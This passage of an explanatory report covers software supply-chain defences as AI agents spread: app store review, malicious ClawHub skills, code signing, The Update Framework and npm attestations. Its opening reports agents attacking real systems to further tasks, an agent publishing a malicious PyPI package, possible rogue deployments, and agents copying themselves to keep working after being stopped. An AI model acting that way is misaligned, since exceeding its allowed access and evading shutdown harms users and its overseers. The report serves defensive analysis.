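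However, an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August. The larger search also covered only one company's models, and nobody has comparable records for open-weight models.

A large outbreak is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because an agent running on millions of machines would use enough electricity, processor time or paid model access to attract attention. But a few unauthorized copies on badly monitored servers could easily have escaped notice, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for months.

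Unauthorized agents could also run on AI developers' own networks. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents there could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

An agent could start spreading without any wish to reproduce. The agents in the July incidents attacked real systems because doing so seemed to help with a task, and an agent might copy itself for the same reason, for example to finish a long job faster or to keep working after somebody stops the original. Air and colleagues expect agents to have more reason to copy themselves as companies train models to pursue longer-term goals. The argument is plausible, but so far it rests on theory and on situations that researchers designed to provoke such behavior.

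## App store and registry rules

The agent that published a malicious package on PyPI in 2026 needed only an email address and a free account. Apple's App Store and Google Play would have required a verified identity and examined the app before anyone could install it. But most agent software reaches computers through registries and marketplaces that check much less, and even the strict stores mainly check what a program does around the time they approve it.

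### From developer account to removal

Apple and Google first charge developers a fee and check their legal identity, whether they are a person or a company. This lets the stores hold somebody responsible for each app and makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. In its account of 2025, Google credits developer verification and testing requirements with keeping malicious developers out. It is extending verification to Android apps distributed outside Google Play.

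An AI agent working alone might well fail these checks, since Mythos 5 couldn't even get a phone number during the PyPI incident. But an agent working for an established software company wouldn't face them, because the company already has an account.

Apple reviews app updates as well as new apps, using both people and AI. In 2025, it reviewed 9.1 million submissions, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2.09 million of them, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The rejections included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). The figures don't show how many submissions were dangerous. Apple's largest category of rejections, "performance", covers everything from crashes to hidden features.

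Google blocked 1.75 million apps from Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google says better defenses discourage bad developers from trying. That may be true, but the number would also fall if Google's checks missed more bad apps. Google's count isn't comparable with Apple's, because Apple counts submissions rather than apps, and a developer may submit one app several times.

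The stores also limit what an approved app can do. Phone apps run in a sandbox that blocks access to other apps' files, and they need the user's permission to use things like contacts or the camera. For the Mac App Store, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a sandbox and forbid apps from requesting full administrator rights. Apps also need the user's consent to start at login or to keep running after the user quits them, and they may update only through the store. OpenClaw, which runs continuously and can carry out commands on the machine, would need major changes to meet these rules, but it doesn't have to because users can install it from npm.

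Google keeps rechecking apps on Google Play after their release. Play Protect, a scanner built into Android, also examines apps from other sources, and in 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious ones. Apple removed 166,899 apps from its store that year. It cited fraud for 90,608 of them and its design rules for another 72,271, and it describes the design removals as a cleanup of outdated apps. It also closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud. Removing an app from a store prevents new installations, but deleting it from people's devices is a separate step.

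Registries and add-on marketplaces have fewer controls. The table includes ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, and the marketplace for VS Code, the editor Cline makes its extension for.

| Store | Who may publish | Checks before release | What the software can reach | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Paying developers with a verified identity | Malware scan and review of every app and update | Its own sandbox, plus what the user permits | Removal of apps and closure of accounts |
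| Google Play | Paying developers with a verified identity | Automated checks and human review | Its own sandbox, plus what the user permits | Repeated checks, and scans on the phone |
| VS Code marketplace | Anyone with a Microsoft account | Automated malware scan | Whatever the editor can reach | Further scans and user reports |
| npm | Anyone with an npm account | No human review | Whatever the user running it can reach | Scans by npm and outside companies |
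| ClawHub | In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old | Automated scan, since February 2026 | Usually whatever the agent can reach | Daily scans and user reports |

The stores and registries that check software least tend to distribute the software with the most access to users' machines. Model hubs such as Hugging Face also publish without human review. This is because developers need tools that can change files and run other programs, and an open registry couldn't function if a person had to approve every release. But it also makes it easiest for an agent to reach the machines on which it could do the most.

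### XcodeGhost

In September 2015, security researchers found code in approved iPhone apps that the apps' developers hadn't written. The developers had used altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building apps. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so many developers there got Xcode from file-sharing sites. Somebody had posted versions on those sites that added code, which researchers called XcodeGhost, to the apps built with them.

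Apple's reviewers approved these apps, including a version of WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. The total was about 2,500 apps and 128 million users, according to internal emails that emerged in 2021 in Epic Games's lawsuit against Apple. The store delivered tampered code to over fifty times as many people as the compromised version of CCleaner reached.

Identity checks didn't stop XcodeGhost, because the developers were honest and had used their own accounts. Apple's review missed the added code even though it was in the finished files Apple had. The sandbox was more effective, because XcodeGhost couldn't freely read other apps' data, though it did collect basic information about the device and the infected app. Apple removed the infected apps it identified, and developers rebuilt them with genuine copies of Xcode.

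An agent hidden in an honest developer's app would face the same limits. It could call a hosted model and use whatever data the app already had, but it couldn't install itself elsewhere on the phone or run for long in the background. An agent hidden in an npm package on a laptop would have far more freedom.

### Code that arrives after review

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps to download, install or run code that adds or changes features, because an approved app could otherwise download a different program after review. Educational apps have a narrow exception if users can see and edit all of the code. The rule also covers iPhone apps distributed outside Apple's store in the European Union and Japan, because Apple checks those apps too.

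Apple allows some software that isn't part of the reviewed package, such as chatbots, plug-ins and small web-based apps that run inside a larger one, but holds the developer responsible for it. Apple revised its rules on such software in November 2025, according to *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025).

An app distributed through Google Play may update itself only through Google Play and may not download executable files from anywhere else. Google exempts code that has only indirect access to Android's functions, such as JavaScript in a web page, but this code must not enable violations of Google's other policies.

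#### The dispute over coding apps

Apple's rule led to a dispute over "vibe coding" apps, in which users describe a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. In March 2026, The Information reported that Apple was holding up updates to two such apps, Replit and Vibecode. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), Apple objected to Replit showing generated programs inside the Replit app, and seemed likely to approve a version that opened them in a separate browser. Reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its updates if the app stopped generating software for Apple devices.

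Apple said that it had no rule against vibe coding and had stayed in contact with the developer about the violations. It pointed to guideline 2.5.2 and to its somewhat looser developer license, which allows downloaded code that doesn't change an app's primary purpose.

The demand on Replit makes some sense as a security measure, because an app can give the web pages it displays access to functions that pages in an ordinary browser lack. The demand on Vibecode is harder to justify, because software made for Apple devices would still need Apple's approval to enter the store. Some developers suspect that Apple wanted to steer people toward Xcode, which competes with these tools. Replit's app dropped from first to third among free developer tools after its last update in January. The company partly blamed its inability to release updates, according to a person familiar with the situation.

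Apple treated another coding app, Anything, more harshly, removing it from the store twice, according to *Apple Blocks Vibe Coding Apps on the App Store*. Anything is presumably the $100 million startup that TBPN Digest (2026) describes without naming. In that account, Apple also refused a version that moved the generated code into a web view, a browser window inside the app. The refusal would be consistent with Apple's objection to Replit.

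#### Apps that change on a server's instruction

Some developers have evaded review without having their apps download new programs. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of which posed as everyday services such as language tutors. The network's operators used a server they controlled to choose which users saw a feature for making sexual images from photographs of real people. The apps were in both Apple's and Google's stores, and the operators had been publishing them for about a year, at times dozens a week.

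Apple responded on October 16, 2026 with a new guideline, 2.5.19, against apps that behave one way during review and another way afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, points out that Apple presented this as a restatement of an existing ban. Tsai, who develops Mac software, argues that App Review can't prevent this kind of deception, only punish it later. He seems to be right about one-time reviews, and Google's repeated checks didn't stop the network either.

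#### How the rules apply to agents

An agent that writes a program on an iPhone and runs it there to gain a new ability would fairly clearly break Apple's guideline 2.5.2. If the agent runs the program on a remote server, the phone only displays the result, and the rule probably doesn't apply. Google's ban on executable files restricts agents less, because much of what they write is in languages such as JavaScript and Python, which Google treats separately.

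Neither company's rule on downloaded code clearly covers an agent that receives new instructions as text. A developer can rewrite those instructions, or switch to a different hosted model, without submitting an update. This can change nearly everything the app does, whereas a similar server-side change to a conventional app would be as minor as changing the color of a button.

Apple could still apply its rule against hidden features, which requires developers to describe every new function to reviewers in specific terms. But a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of functions, and Yang and colleagues argue that no one can list in advance the tools and information it depends on. A reviewer can test an agent on only a few requests, and testers of model weights face roughly the same difficulty.

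This suggests that stores should rely less on predicting an agent's behavior and more on limiting what it can reach.

### What operating systems require of agents

Apple has begun to tighten such limits on the Mac. On October 2, according to AppleInsider's *Apple moves to protect private Mac data from overreaching AI apps* (2026), the company announced new controls on Full Disk Access, which lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including mail and messages. Apple said that users would have to take "very explicit" action to grant it, and that the risks would grow as agents became more capable. In mid-November, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on the resulting changes.

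The notice followed a dispute over Muse, an agent made by Meta. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports that the journalist Jason Aten said Muse had read and uploaded his private messages although he had declined to connect them. Heer found the story confusing because Aten hadn't clearly described the circumstances. Heer also worried about Apple's statement that the permission exists for backup apps, since he uses it for disk utilities, a design program and Terminal, the Mac's command-line program.

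An agent started from Terminal can generally use the permissions that the owner gave to Terminal, so it may never have to ask for its own. But the operating system enforces permissions wherever the software came from, so they can restrain agents that no app store has reviewed.

Apple's own assistant works with other apps in a more controlled way. Developers declare which actions their app offers, such as placing an order, and the assistant can carry them out. A list of declared actions is much easier to review than an agent with access to the whole disk. Apple announced in *Siri AI is now open to all developers* that all developers could use a test version of this system, but said the terms and usage policies would follow later.

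In October 2025, Microsoft said that agents on Windows should run under separate accounts with limited permissions. Apple requires apps to get explicit permission before they share personal data with another company's AI, 9to5Mac reported. That rule would apply to many agents that call a hosted model, but it protects users' privacy and does little to prevent agents from spreading.

### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

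OpenClaw users can extend their agents with add-ons called skills, which consist largely of written instructions and may include code. A malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the agent may follow the skill's instructions with all the access its owner has given it. In the AgentWorm experiment, a skill from the ClawHub registry was the most effective way to deliver the worm.

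Attackers exploited this almost immediately. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, the security company Koi reported on February 1, 2026, that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub (12%) were malicious. Koi linked 335 of them to a single campaign, so the high percentage mostly reflects how easily one group could flood the marketplace. The antivirus company Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% of the skills it had analyzed in the first few weeks.

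In another widely quoted count, Snyk, also a security company, found at least one critical security flaw in 534 of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, according to ReversingLabs. This differs from a malware count because it includes skills that only handled passwords and keys carelessly, as well as skills that contained malware. ReversingLabs also cites a Koi study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than twice Koi's February count.

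OpenClaw responded that month by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, check every skill. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills that the scan finds harmless, attaches warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day. The maintainers warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", according to TechInformed.

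Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked. Two of them installed programs that steal information from Macs. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so finding only five, compared with the hundreds in February, isn't evidence that the rest were safe.

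The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed one of the five in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. A marketplace that scans every skill daily should be able to act on a published warning within two months. Failing to do so is more troubling than failing to detect something new.

Another of the five was presented as a financial adviser and steered users toward products that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations after installation by editing a file on a website. The skill itself would stay the same, so ClawHub's daily scans would have found nothing new in it. Apple's reviewers missed the apps that WIRED investigated for much the same reason.

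In June, ClawHub announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which now runs its own analysis tool on all skills and helps document what each one does. Owners who check this documentation could compare it with what their agents actually do. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, wants marketplaces to go further, with signed skills, clearer information about publishers and better records.

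### Legal duties in Britain and the European Union

App stores have written most of the rules so far. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for app stores and developers in December 2022. Stores that adopt the code agree to check new apps and updates for security problems. Once they verify that an app is clearly malicious, they should withdraw it within 48 hours. They should also contact developers who haven't updated an app for two years, which could help with abandoned programs such as X_Trader.

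The 48-hour deadline starts only once the store has confirmed the problem, so it puts little pressure on a store that investigates slowly. The government wrote the code mainly for stores on consumer devices such as phones, games consoles and televisions. The code doesn't obviously cover npm, and whether it would cover ClawHub is unclear at best.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has legal force. It applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, and the largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its duties take effect in stages:

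| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The law enters into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Companies must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | The remaining requirements, including those on updates |

The reporting duty, which ReversingLabs describes as now in effect, also covers products that were already on the market. A company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. One example of a severe incident in the law is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel a company uses to release security updates.

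The tampered release of Cline came out nearly seven months before this duty's start date. The release would have been an awkward case anyway, because OpenClaw, the program it installed, isn't itself malware. Even 24 hours is a long time when a worm spreads as fast as the one in the TanStack packages. The duty is more likely to help with a slow compromise like SolarWinds, in which one victim's early warning could lead others to check their own systems.

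From December 2027, companies must also provide security updates without delay and free of charge, generally for at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically by default, with an easy way for users to opt out. These rules will close many security holes, but they also mean that more machines will accept new code without anyone's involvement.

A less noticed provision partly offsets this by requiring companies to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Vendors would then find it harder to make customers accept an unwanted agent to get an urgent security fix. The effect depends largely on how strictly the authorities interpret "feasible", since vendors often say their features and fixes are intertwined.

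The law largely exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity, and it places lighter duties on organizations that support such software. Many npm packages and ClawHub skills will therefore remain outside its main requirements. Companies that build those packages into their own products will have to check them.

### For and against central gatekeepers

The best argument for a central gatekeeper is that one organization can act for all users. Apple or Google can reject an unwanted agent once and bar its developer from publishing again. npm's users have to rely on volunteers and security companies, who may miss it.

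A store that delivers updates automatically can also repair damage quickly. Apple's store performs about 46.6 billion automatic app updates in an average week, compared with 0.7 billion that users start themselves. If CCleaner had updated through a store, most of the people who kept the tampered version would probably have received the clean one without needing to hear about the problem.

The same figures are also the best argument that a gatekeeper is a single point of failure. Nearly 99% of the App Store's updates install automatically, so when review misses harmful code, as it did with XcodeGhost, the store spreads it. Review also doesn't cover the gatekeeper's own products. Apple's guidelines restrict other developers' apps that drain the battery or run unrelated background processes, but Apple installs multi-gigabyte models through system updates that no outside store reviews.

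A further problem is that both gatekeepers sell products that compete with the apps they judge. Apple decides which coding apps may update while it offers Xcode, and it is tightening other agents' access to the Mac while it promotes Siri AI. Its security reasons can be genuine, as the concern about Full Disk Access seems to be, but developers have no independent way to check whether Apple would have made the same decision about its own product.

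Developers also have little chance of reversing a decision. In 2025, they appealed 10,127 account closures and 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 499 accounts and 423 apps. Apple says most of the appeals came from developers it had removed for fraud or illegality. In posts that Tsai quotes, Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review, describes a developer whose termination letter named no app, date or specific offense. In his time, a separate fraud team decided on such terminations, but he says App Review has issued them itself since about mid-2026, with no apparent oversight.

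Governments can also use a central store to have apps removed. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 after government demands, 1,213 of them at Russia's request. It removes an app only from the store of the country that demanded its removal. The United States accounted for 39 of the removals, all of them apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that a US law had temporarily banned from the store.

That count understates government pressure. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the attorney general said her department had demanded it. The count doesn't include ICEBlock, because all 39 US removals were ByteDance apps. China already has a more formal system of control for AI apps. Apple has added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple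 adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). An app store's power to block dangerous agents can also be used to block agents that a government merely dislikes.

The EU and Japan have tried to keep some central checking while opening the market. Developers there can distribute iPhone apps through other stores, but Apple still checks the apps against some of its guidelines. These include the rules on hidden features and downloaded code, but not the general ban on pornography or the requirement to use Apple's payment system. This separates security from most of Apple's other interests, but Apple still decides what counts as a security problem, and the other stores must accept its decisions.

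## Code signing and records of origin

An app store can enforce its decisions only if phones can tell an approved app from an altered copy, which they do by checking a digital signature on the file. Most desktop updaters also check signatures, including those for software that no store has reviewed. Signing therefore protects many more update channels than store review does, but a valid signature reveals much less about the software than store approval does.

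### How signing works

The publisher's signing tool first computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a one-page script or a terabyte of model weights. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different hash.

The tool then uses the publisher's private key, a secret number, to turn the hash into a signature. The user's machine computes the hash of the file it received and checks it against the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have:

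signature = Sign(private key, hash of the original file)

accept the file if Verify(public key, hash of the received file, signature) succeeds

The machine must also check whose public key it is using. According to Encryption Consulting's *Code Signing Best Practices in the SDLC*, the signature comes with a certificate and a chain of further certificates leading to a trusted root. The certificate ties the key to a named publisher and is issued by a certificate authority, usually a company that checks publishers' identities. The operating system typically includes the root certificate.

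Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), writing for the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, say that a signature proves nobody has modified the code and identifies who signed it. Neither fact shows that the code is safe. Cooper and colleagues also treat the developer and the signer as separate roles, and in many companies the signer is a server that signs whatever the build system sends it. A valid signature is therefore weak evidence that anybody at the company meant to release that file.

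SolarWinds, 3CX and Piriform, the maker of CCleaner, all unknowingly signed tampered releases of their software with their own keys. The tampered Mac version of the 3CX app had also passed notarization, Apple's automated check of Mac software distributed outside its App Store.

### Forged and stolen signatures

Flame, a spying program that researchers exposed in May 2012, carried a forged Microsoft certificate. It could spread across a local network by posing as Windows Update, and other computers accepted it because the certificate appeared to come from Microsoft.

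The attackers had exploited MD5, an outdated hashing method, by making two different certificates with the same hash. A signature depends only on the hash, so the signature that Microsoft's licensing service made for the harmless certificate was also valid for the forged one. Cryptographers had publicly demonstrated a similar attack in 2008, but part of Microsoft's licensing system still used MD5.

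Kaspersky estimated that the Flame malware had infected about 1,000 machines, mostly in the Middle East. The attackers never controlled Microsoft's update servers, so they could deliver their forged Windows update only on networks they had already entered. On June 3, 2012, Microsoft blocked the forgery with an emergency update that made Windows reject the certificates involved.

Attackers more often misuse genuine certificates than forge them. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș examined 325 pieces of signed malware and found valid signatures on 189. Most of the certificates belonged to legitimate companies whose keys the attackers had apparently obtained. In other cases, a certificate authority had issued the certificate to someone impersonating a company.

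VirusTotal, the scanning service that ClawHub uses, published a much larger count in 2022. Its users had uploaded more than a million malicious signed files since January 2021, and 87% of them had valid signatures. The count is of files, and one certificate can sign thousands of them. It also doesn't show how likely a signed program is to be malicious, because it leaves out harmless signed programs.

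The certificate industry has responded with stricter rules. Since June 2023, publishers have had to keep their private keys in hardware designed to prevent copying. The CA/Browser Forum is the body in which certificate authorities and software makers agree on standards. Its *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. Both rules make a stolen key less useful. They do much less against an intruder in the build system, who doesn't need to copy the key if the company's own server will request the signature.

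### Dividing trust among several keys

A publisher that signs its updates with a single key can lose control of its update channel if that key is stolen. The Update Framework, an open specification that researchers began developing in 2009, divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the key belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that updaters should trust for every role | Offline |
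| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists of files | Often online |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is current | Online |

An updater fetches the timestamp file first and can stop there if nothing has changed. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot, the list of targets and then the update itself, which it rejects unless the hash and size match the signed list. The timestamps also let the updater detect a mirror that keeps serving an old version with known security holes. Someone who stole only the timestamp key couldn't get a malicious file installed.

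Because the list includes file sizes, a mirror can't substitute an enormous file for a small one. But a vendor can still add 15 gigabytes of model weights, since the vendor writes the list.

Each role can also require signatures from more than one key. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* calls the minimum number the signature threshold. In a k-of-n arrangement, updaters accept a file only if at least k of the role's n keys have signed it.

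Suppose that a project has five keys and requires three signatures, and that thieves have a 5% chance of getting each key, independently of the others. The probability that they get three or more is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. (The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four keys out of five.) A project with one key would face a risk of 5%, about 43 times as high. If any one of the five keys were enough, the risk would be about 23%, so adding keys without a threshold makes things worse.

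The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the keys are compromised independently. Five keys on one server offer little more protection than one key, because an intruder who breaks in can take them all. Keeping the keys on five people's separate laptops is safer, unless all five laptops install the same tampered update. A 1% chance of such a shared failure would raise the total risk to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure for independent keys. An early draft of the specification for The Update Framework similarly advised that no single point of failure should give access to both the targets and release keys.

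If thieves get enough of the root keys, the specification says it is safest to assume that they have installed malware on the affected machines, and that safe recovery is nearly impossible.

Google's operating system Fuchsia uses a modified version of the framework, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*. Uptane, an update standard for vehicles, has the same separate roles. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, protects its root keys with the framework and requires three of five keyholders to sign, as in the example.

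The framework is less suited to the automated releases that many projects now use. Its specification forbids relying on automated keys for any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install. But developers like automated releases because they don't have to find three colleagues to sign each one.

Keyholders also need a way to judge what they are signing. At SolarWinds, three honest keyholders would probably have approved the tampered build, because the source code looked normal. A project like XZ Utils, which one volunteer maintained largely alone, would have struggled to find five keyholders.

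### Recording how a file was made

Provenance attestations show where a file came from, which a signature doesn't. npm now creates them automatically for many packages through its trusted publishing feature, which became generally available in July 2025. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), every package published this way includes an attestation unless the project opts out.

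Trusted publishing also removes the long-lived publishing tokens that worms steal. A maintainer tells npm which repository and which automated release process may publish a package. When that process runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing permission that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

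Sigstore checks the identity token and issues a signing certificate that lasts about ten minutes, so the project has no long-term signing key to lose. It also records the signature in a public log, structured so that outsiders can detect deleted or changed entries. A publisher can search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't authorize. The log can't prevent a bad release, though, and it helps only if someone monitors it.

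#### Building the same file twice

Reproducible builds provide a more independent check. Two people who build a program from the same source code should get identical files, so an intruder would have to tamper with both build systems in the same way to escape notice. SLSA recommends comparing a project's release with one that an independent party built on its own machines. Such a comparison would probably have exposed the tampered build at SolarWinds.

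Comparing independent builds would have been less useful for XZ Utils. The false maintainer had put the backdoor in the official release files from which Linux distributions built the program, so two honest builders starting from those files would have produced the same compromised program.

Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work, because details such as the date or the order of files can make two builds of the same code differ. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, has worked on this for more than a decade and can reproduce over 90% of its packages in tests. Most commercial programs don't have public source code, so outsiders can't rebuild them.

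#### How many projects use attestations

Adoption of attestations is growing but far from complete. PyPI reported that about 17% of the files uploaded to it in 2025 came with one. For npm, Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked only the 27 most-downloaded packages. It may also have measured attestations rather than trusted publishing, since it dates trusted publishing to 2023, when npm introduced attestations. Trusted publishing became generally available two years later.

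Attestations protect users only if their tools check for them. The tampered Cline release, for example, had no attestation, and npm still installed it.

### Valid attestations on malicious TanStack packages

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 showed that an attestation can be valid while the package is malicious. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarizes the project's post-mortem. The attacker proposed a change that looked harmless, and the project's automation ran it. This let the attacker contaminate files that the automation kept for reuse. The genuine release process later used those files, and the attacker's code used that process's permissions, rather than a stolen npm token, to publish the packages.

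Many reports said that the packages met SLSA Build Level 3, the specification's strictest build level. Infosecurity Magazine attributes this claim to StepSecurity, which said the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations because the attacker had abused the legitimate release process. The company warned that an attestation confirms which process produced a file, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

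The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the build platform did not meet Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that signs its attestations, and npm's built-in attestations reach that level. Level 3 also requires isolation, which must prevent three things that the TanStack attack did: contaminating stored files that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, and affecting the environment of a later build.

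The SLSA project has an obvious interest in defending its top level, but its argument is convincing because anyone can compare the attack with the published requirements. Other projects would have little reason to aim for Level 3 if it had failed, but if it was missing, adopting it would block this kind of attack.

However, the correction would have been little help to TanStack's users. The SLSA project concedes that the malicious packages' attestations were indistinguishable from genuine ones. The attestations named the right repository, release process and branch, so even a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

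SLSA also lists problems that its attestations can't solve alone:

| Problem | What SLSA suggests |
|---|---|
| An attacker's code runs inside a trusted release process | Better isolation beforehand; no check of the attestation can help afterwards |
| The project's automation has unsafe triggers or too many permissions | Safer settings and the fewest permissions that will work |
| Someone gets malicious source code approved | A separate signed record of who reviewed each change |
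| The source has known security holes, or a dependency is compromised | Further signed records, such as scan results |

On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared release process that somebody else maintains, so they must still trust whoever controls that process.

The TanStack project missed a simpler warning sign. Both automated runs that published the malicious packages failed, because the malware had accidentally broken the project's tests. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ, but TanStack admitted that detection could have taken much longer if the malware hadn't broken the tests.

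In June, GitHub stopped less trusted automated jobs from changing stored files that release jobs share. This blocks the method used against TanStack, but attackers have found others. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes an attack on June 1 in which more than 30 packages from the software company Red Hat also carried valid attestations. The attacker took over a maintainer's account and ran a counterfeit release process from temporary branches (side copies of the source code). A strict check might have worked here, because npm's attestations record the branch and users could have accepted only packages built from the main one.

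In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with a valid attestation. Three such cases in five months suggest that tools should never treat a package as safe just because it has a valid attestation.

### A flaw in how npm identified publishers

The attacks on TanStack and Red Hat required access to the project's automation or to a maintainer's account. In June 2026, the security company Bloom Security reported a flaw that attackers could exploit without either. An attacker could publish new versions of another person's npm package by registering a GitHub repository name that the package's maintainer had abandoned.

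When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name. Someone else can take that name after the owner renames, moves or deletes the repository. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which it includes in its identity tokens, but Zorz reports that npm did not check it. Golan Myers of Bloom compared this to a lock that checks a house's address but not its owner.

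The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw lasted only until the first successful release from the repository. A package was therefore vulnerable only if its maintainer had set up trusted publishing, had never used it to publish from that repository, and no longer held the repository's name.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 such packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. That averages only about 700 per package, but the X_Trader case showed that an attack can spread from a little-used program to a popular one if someone who installs the first also works on the second.

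Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package. The resulting release carried a valid attestation naming the new repository. Because that repository had taken over the old name, a user who compared only the names would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

GitHub confirmed the report within three days but announced a fix only on October 2, almost four months after receiving it. Bloom says GitHub didn't answer six follow-up messages in between. A new trusted publishing setup now expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours, and that first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz points out that GitHub didn't say whether setups used to publish before the change were tied in the same way. If The Hacker News' description is right, they already were. Myers said it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

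*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* includes an earlier case of the same underlying mistake, MavenGate, in which new owners of expired web domains and abandoned GitHub usernames gained control of the packages connected to them.

Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because agents install so much software. It estimates that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and almost 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, also reports two to three installations a day on developers' machines, or at most about 90 a month. The figures are consistent only if the daily rate is per agent, since those machines run five or more agents.

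Bloom sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical. It says that it blocked one customer's agent from installing a vulnerable package, but nothing indicates that anyone had tampered with that package. The estimates still suggest that people can't check attestations by hand for hundreds of installations a month, so the tools that agents use would have to check them.

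### Approval by a person

Some of npm's newer controls bring a person back into the release process. With staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, npm holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code or a security key. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that let automated tools submit a version for approval but not publish it. Starting in January 2027, GitHub aims to block direct publishing with tokens that skip the second factor.

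Staged publishing is a weaker safeguard than requiring three of five signatures, because one careless maintainer can approve a bad release. It would still slow an intruder considerably, since a maintainer would have to approve every release. But staged publishing is optional, and the January deadline apparently doesn't affect trusted publishing. A hijacked release process like TanStack's could still publish directly in a project that doesn't require approval.

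The same control suits a software team that uses an AI agent. The agent can write the code and prepare the release, and a person decides whether to publish it. This works only if the agent can't use the maintainer's second factor. That is not a safe assumption when the agent runs on the maintainer's computer with access to email and saved passwords.

### Signing model weights

Publishers can sign a model much as they sign a program. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. If an attacker then replaces even one file out of dozens, the signature check fails.

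Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. No good public count exists of other publishers that sign their models, and the programs that download models from hubs generally don't require a signature.

Signing would help against an attacker who took over a hub account and replaced a popular model, if the signing key was kept elsewhere. It would help less with the compressed versions that many people run at home. Compression changes almost every number in the weights, so the original signature no longer matches and the user has to trust whoever made the smaller version.

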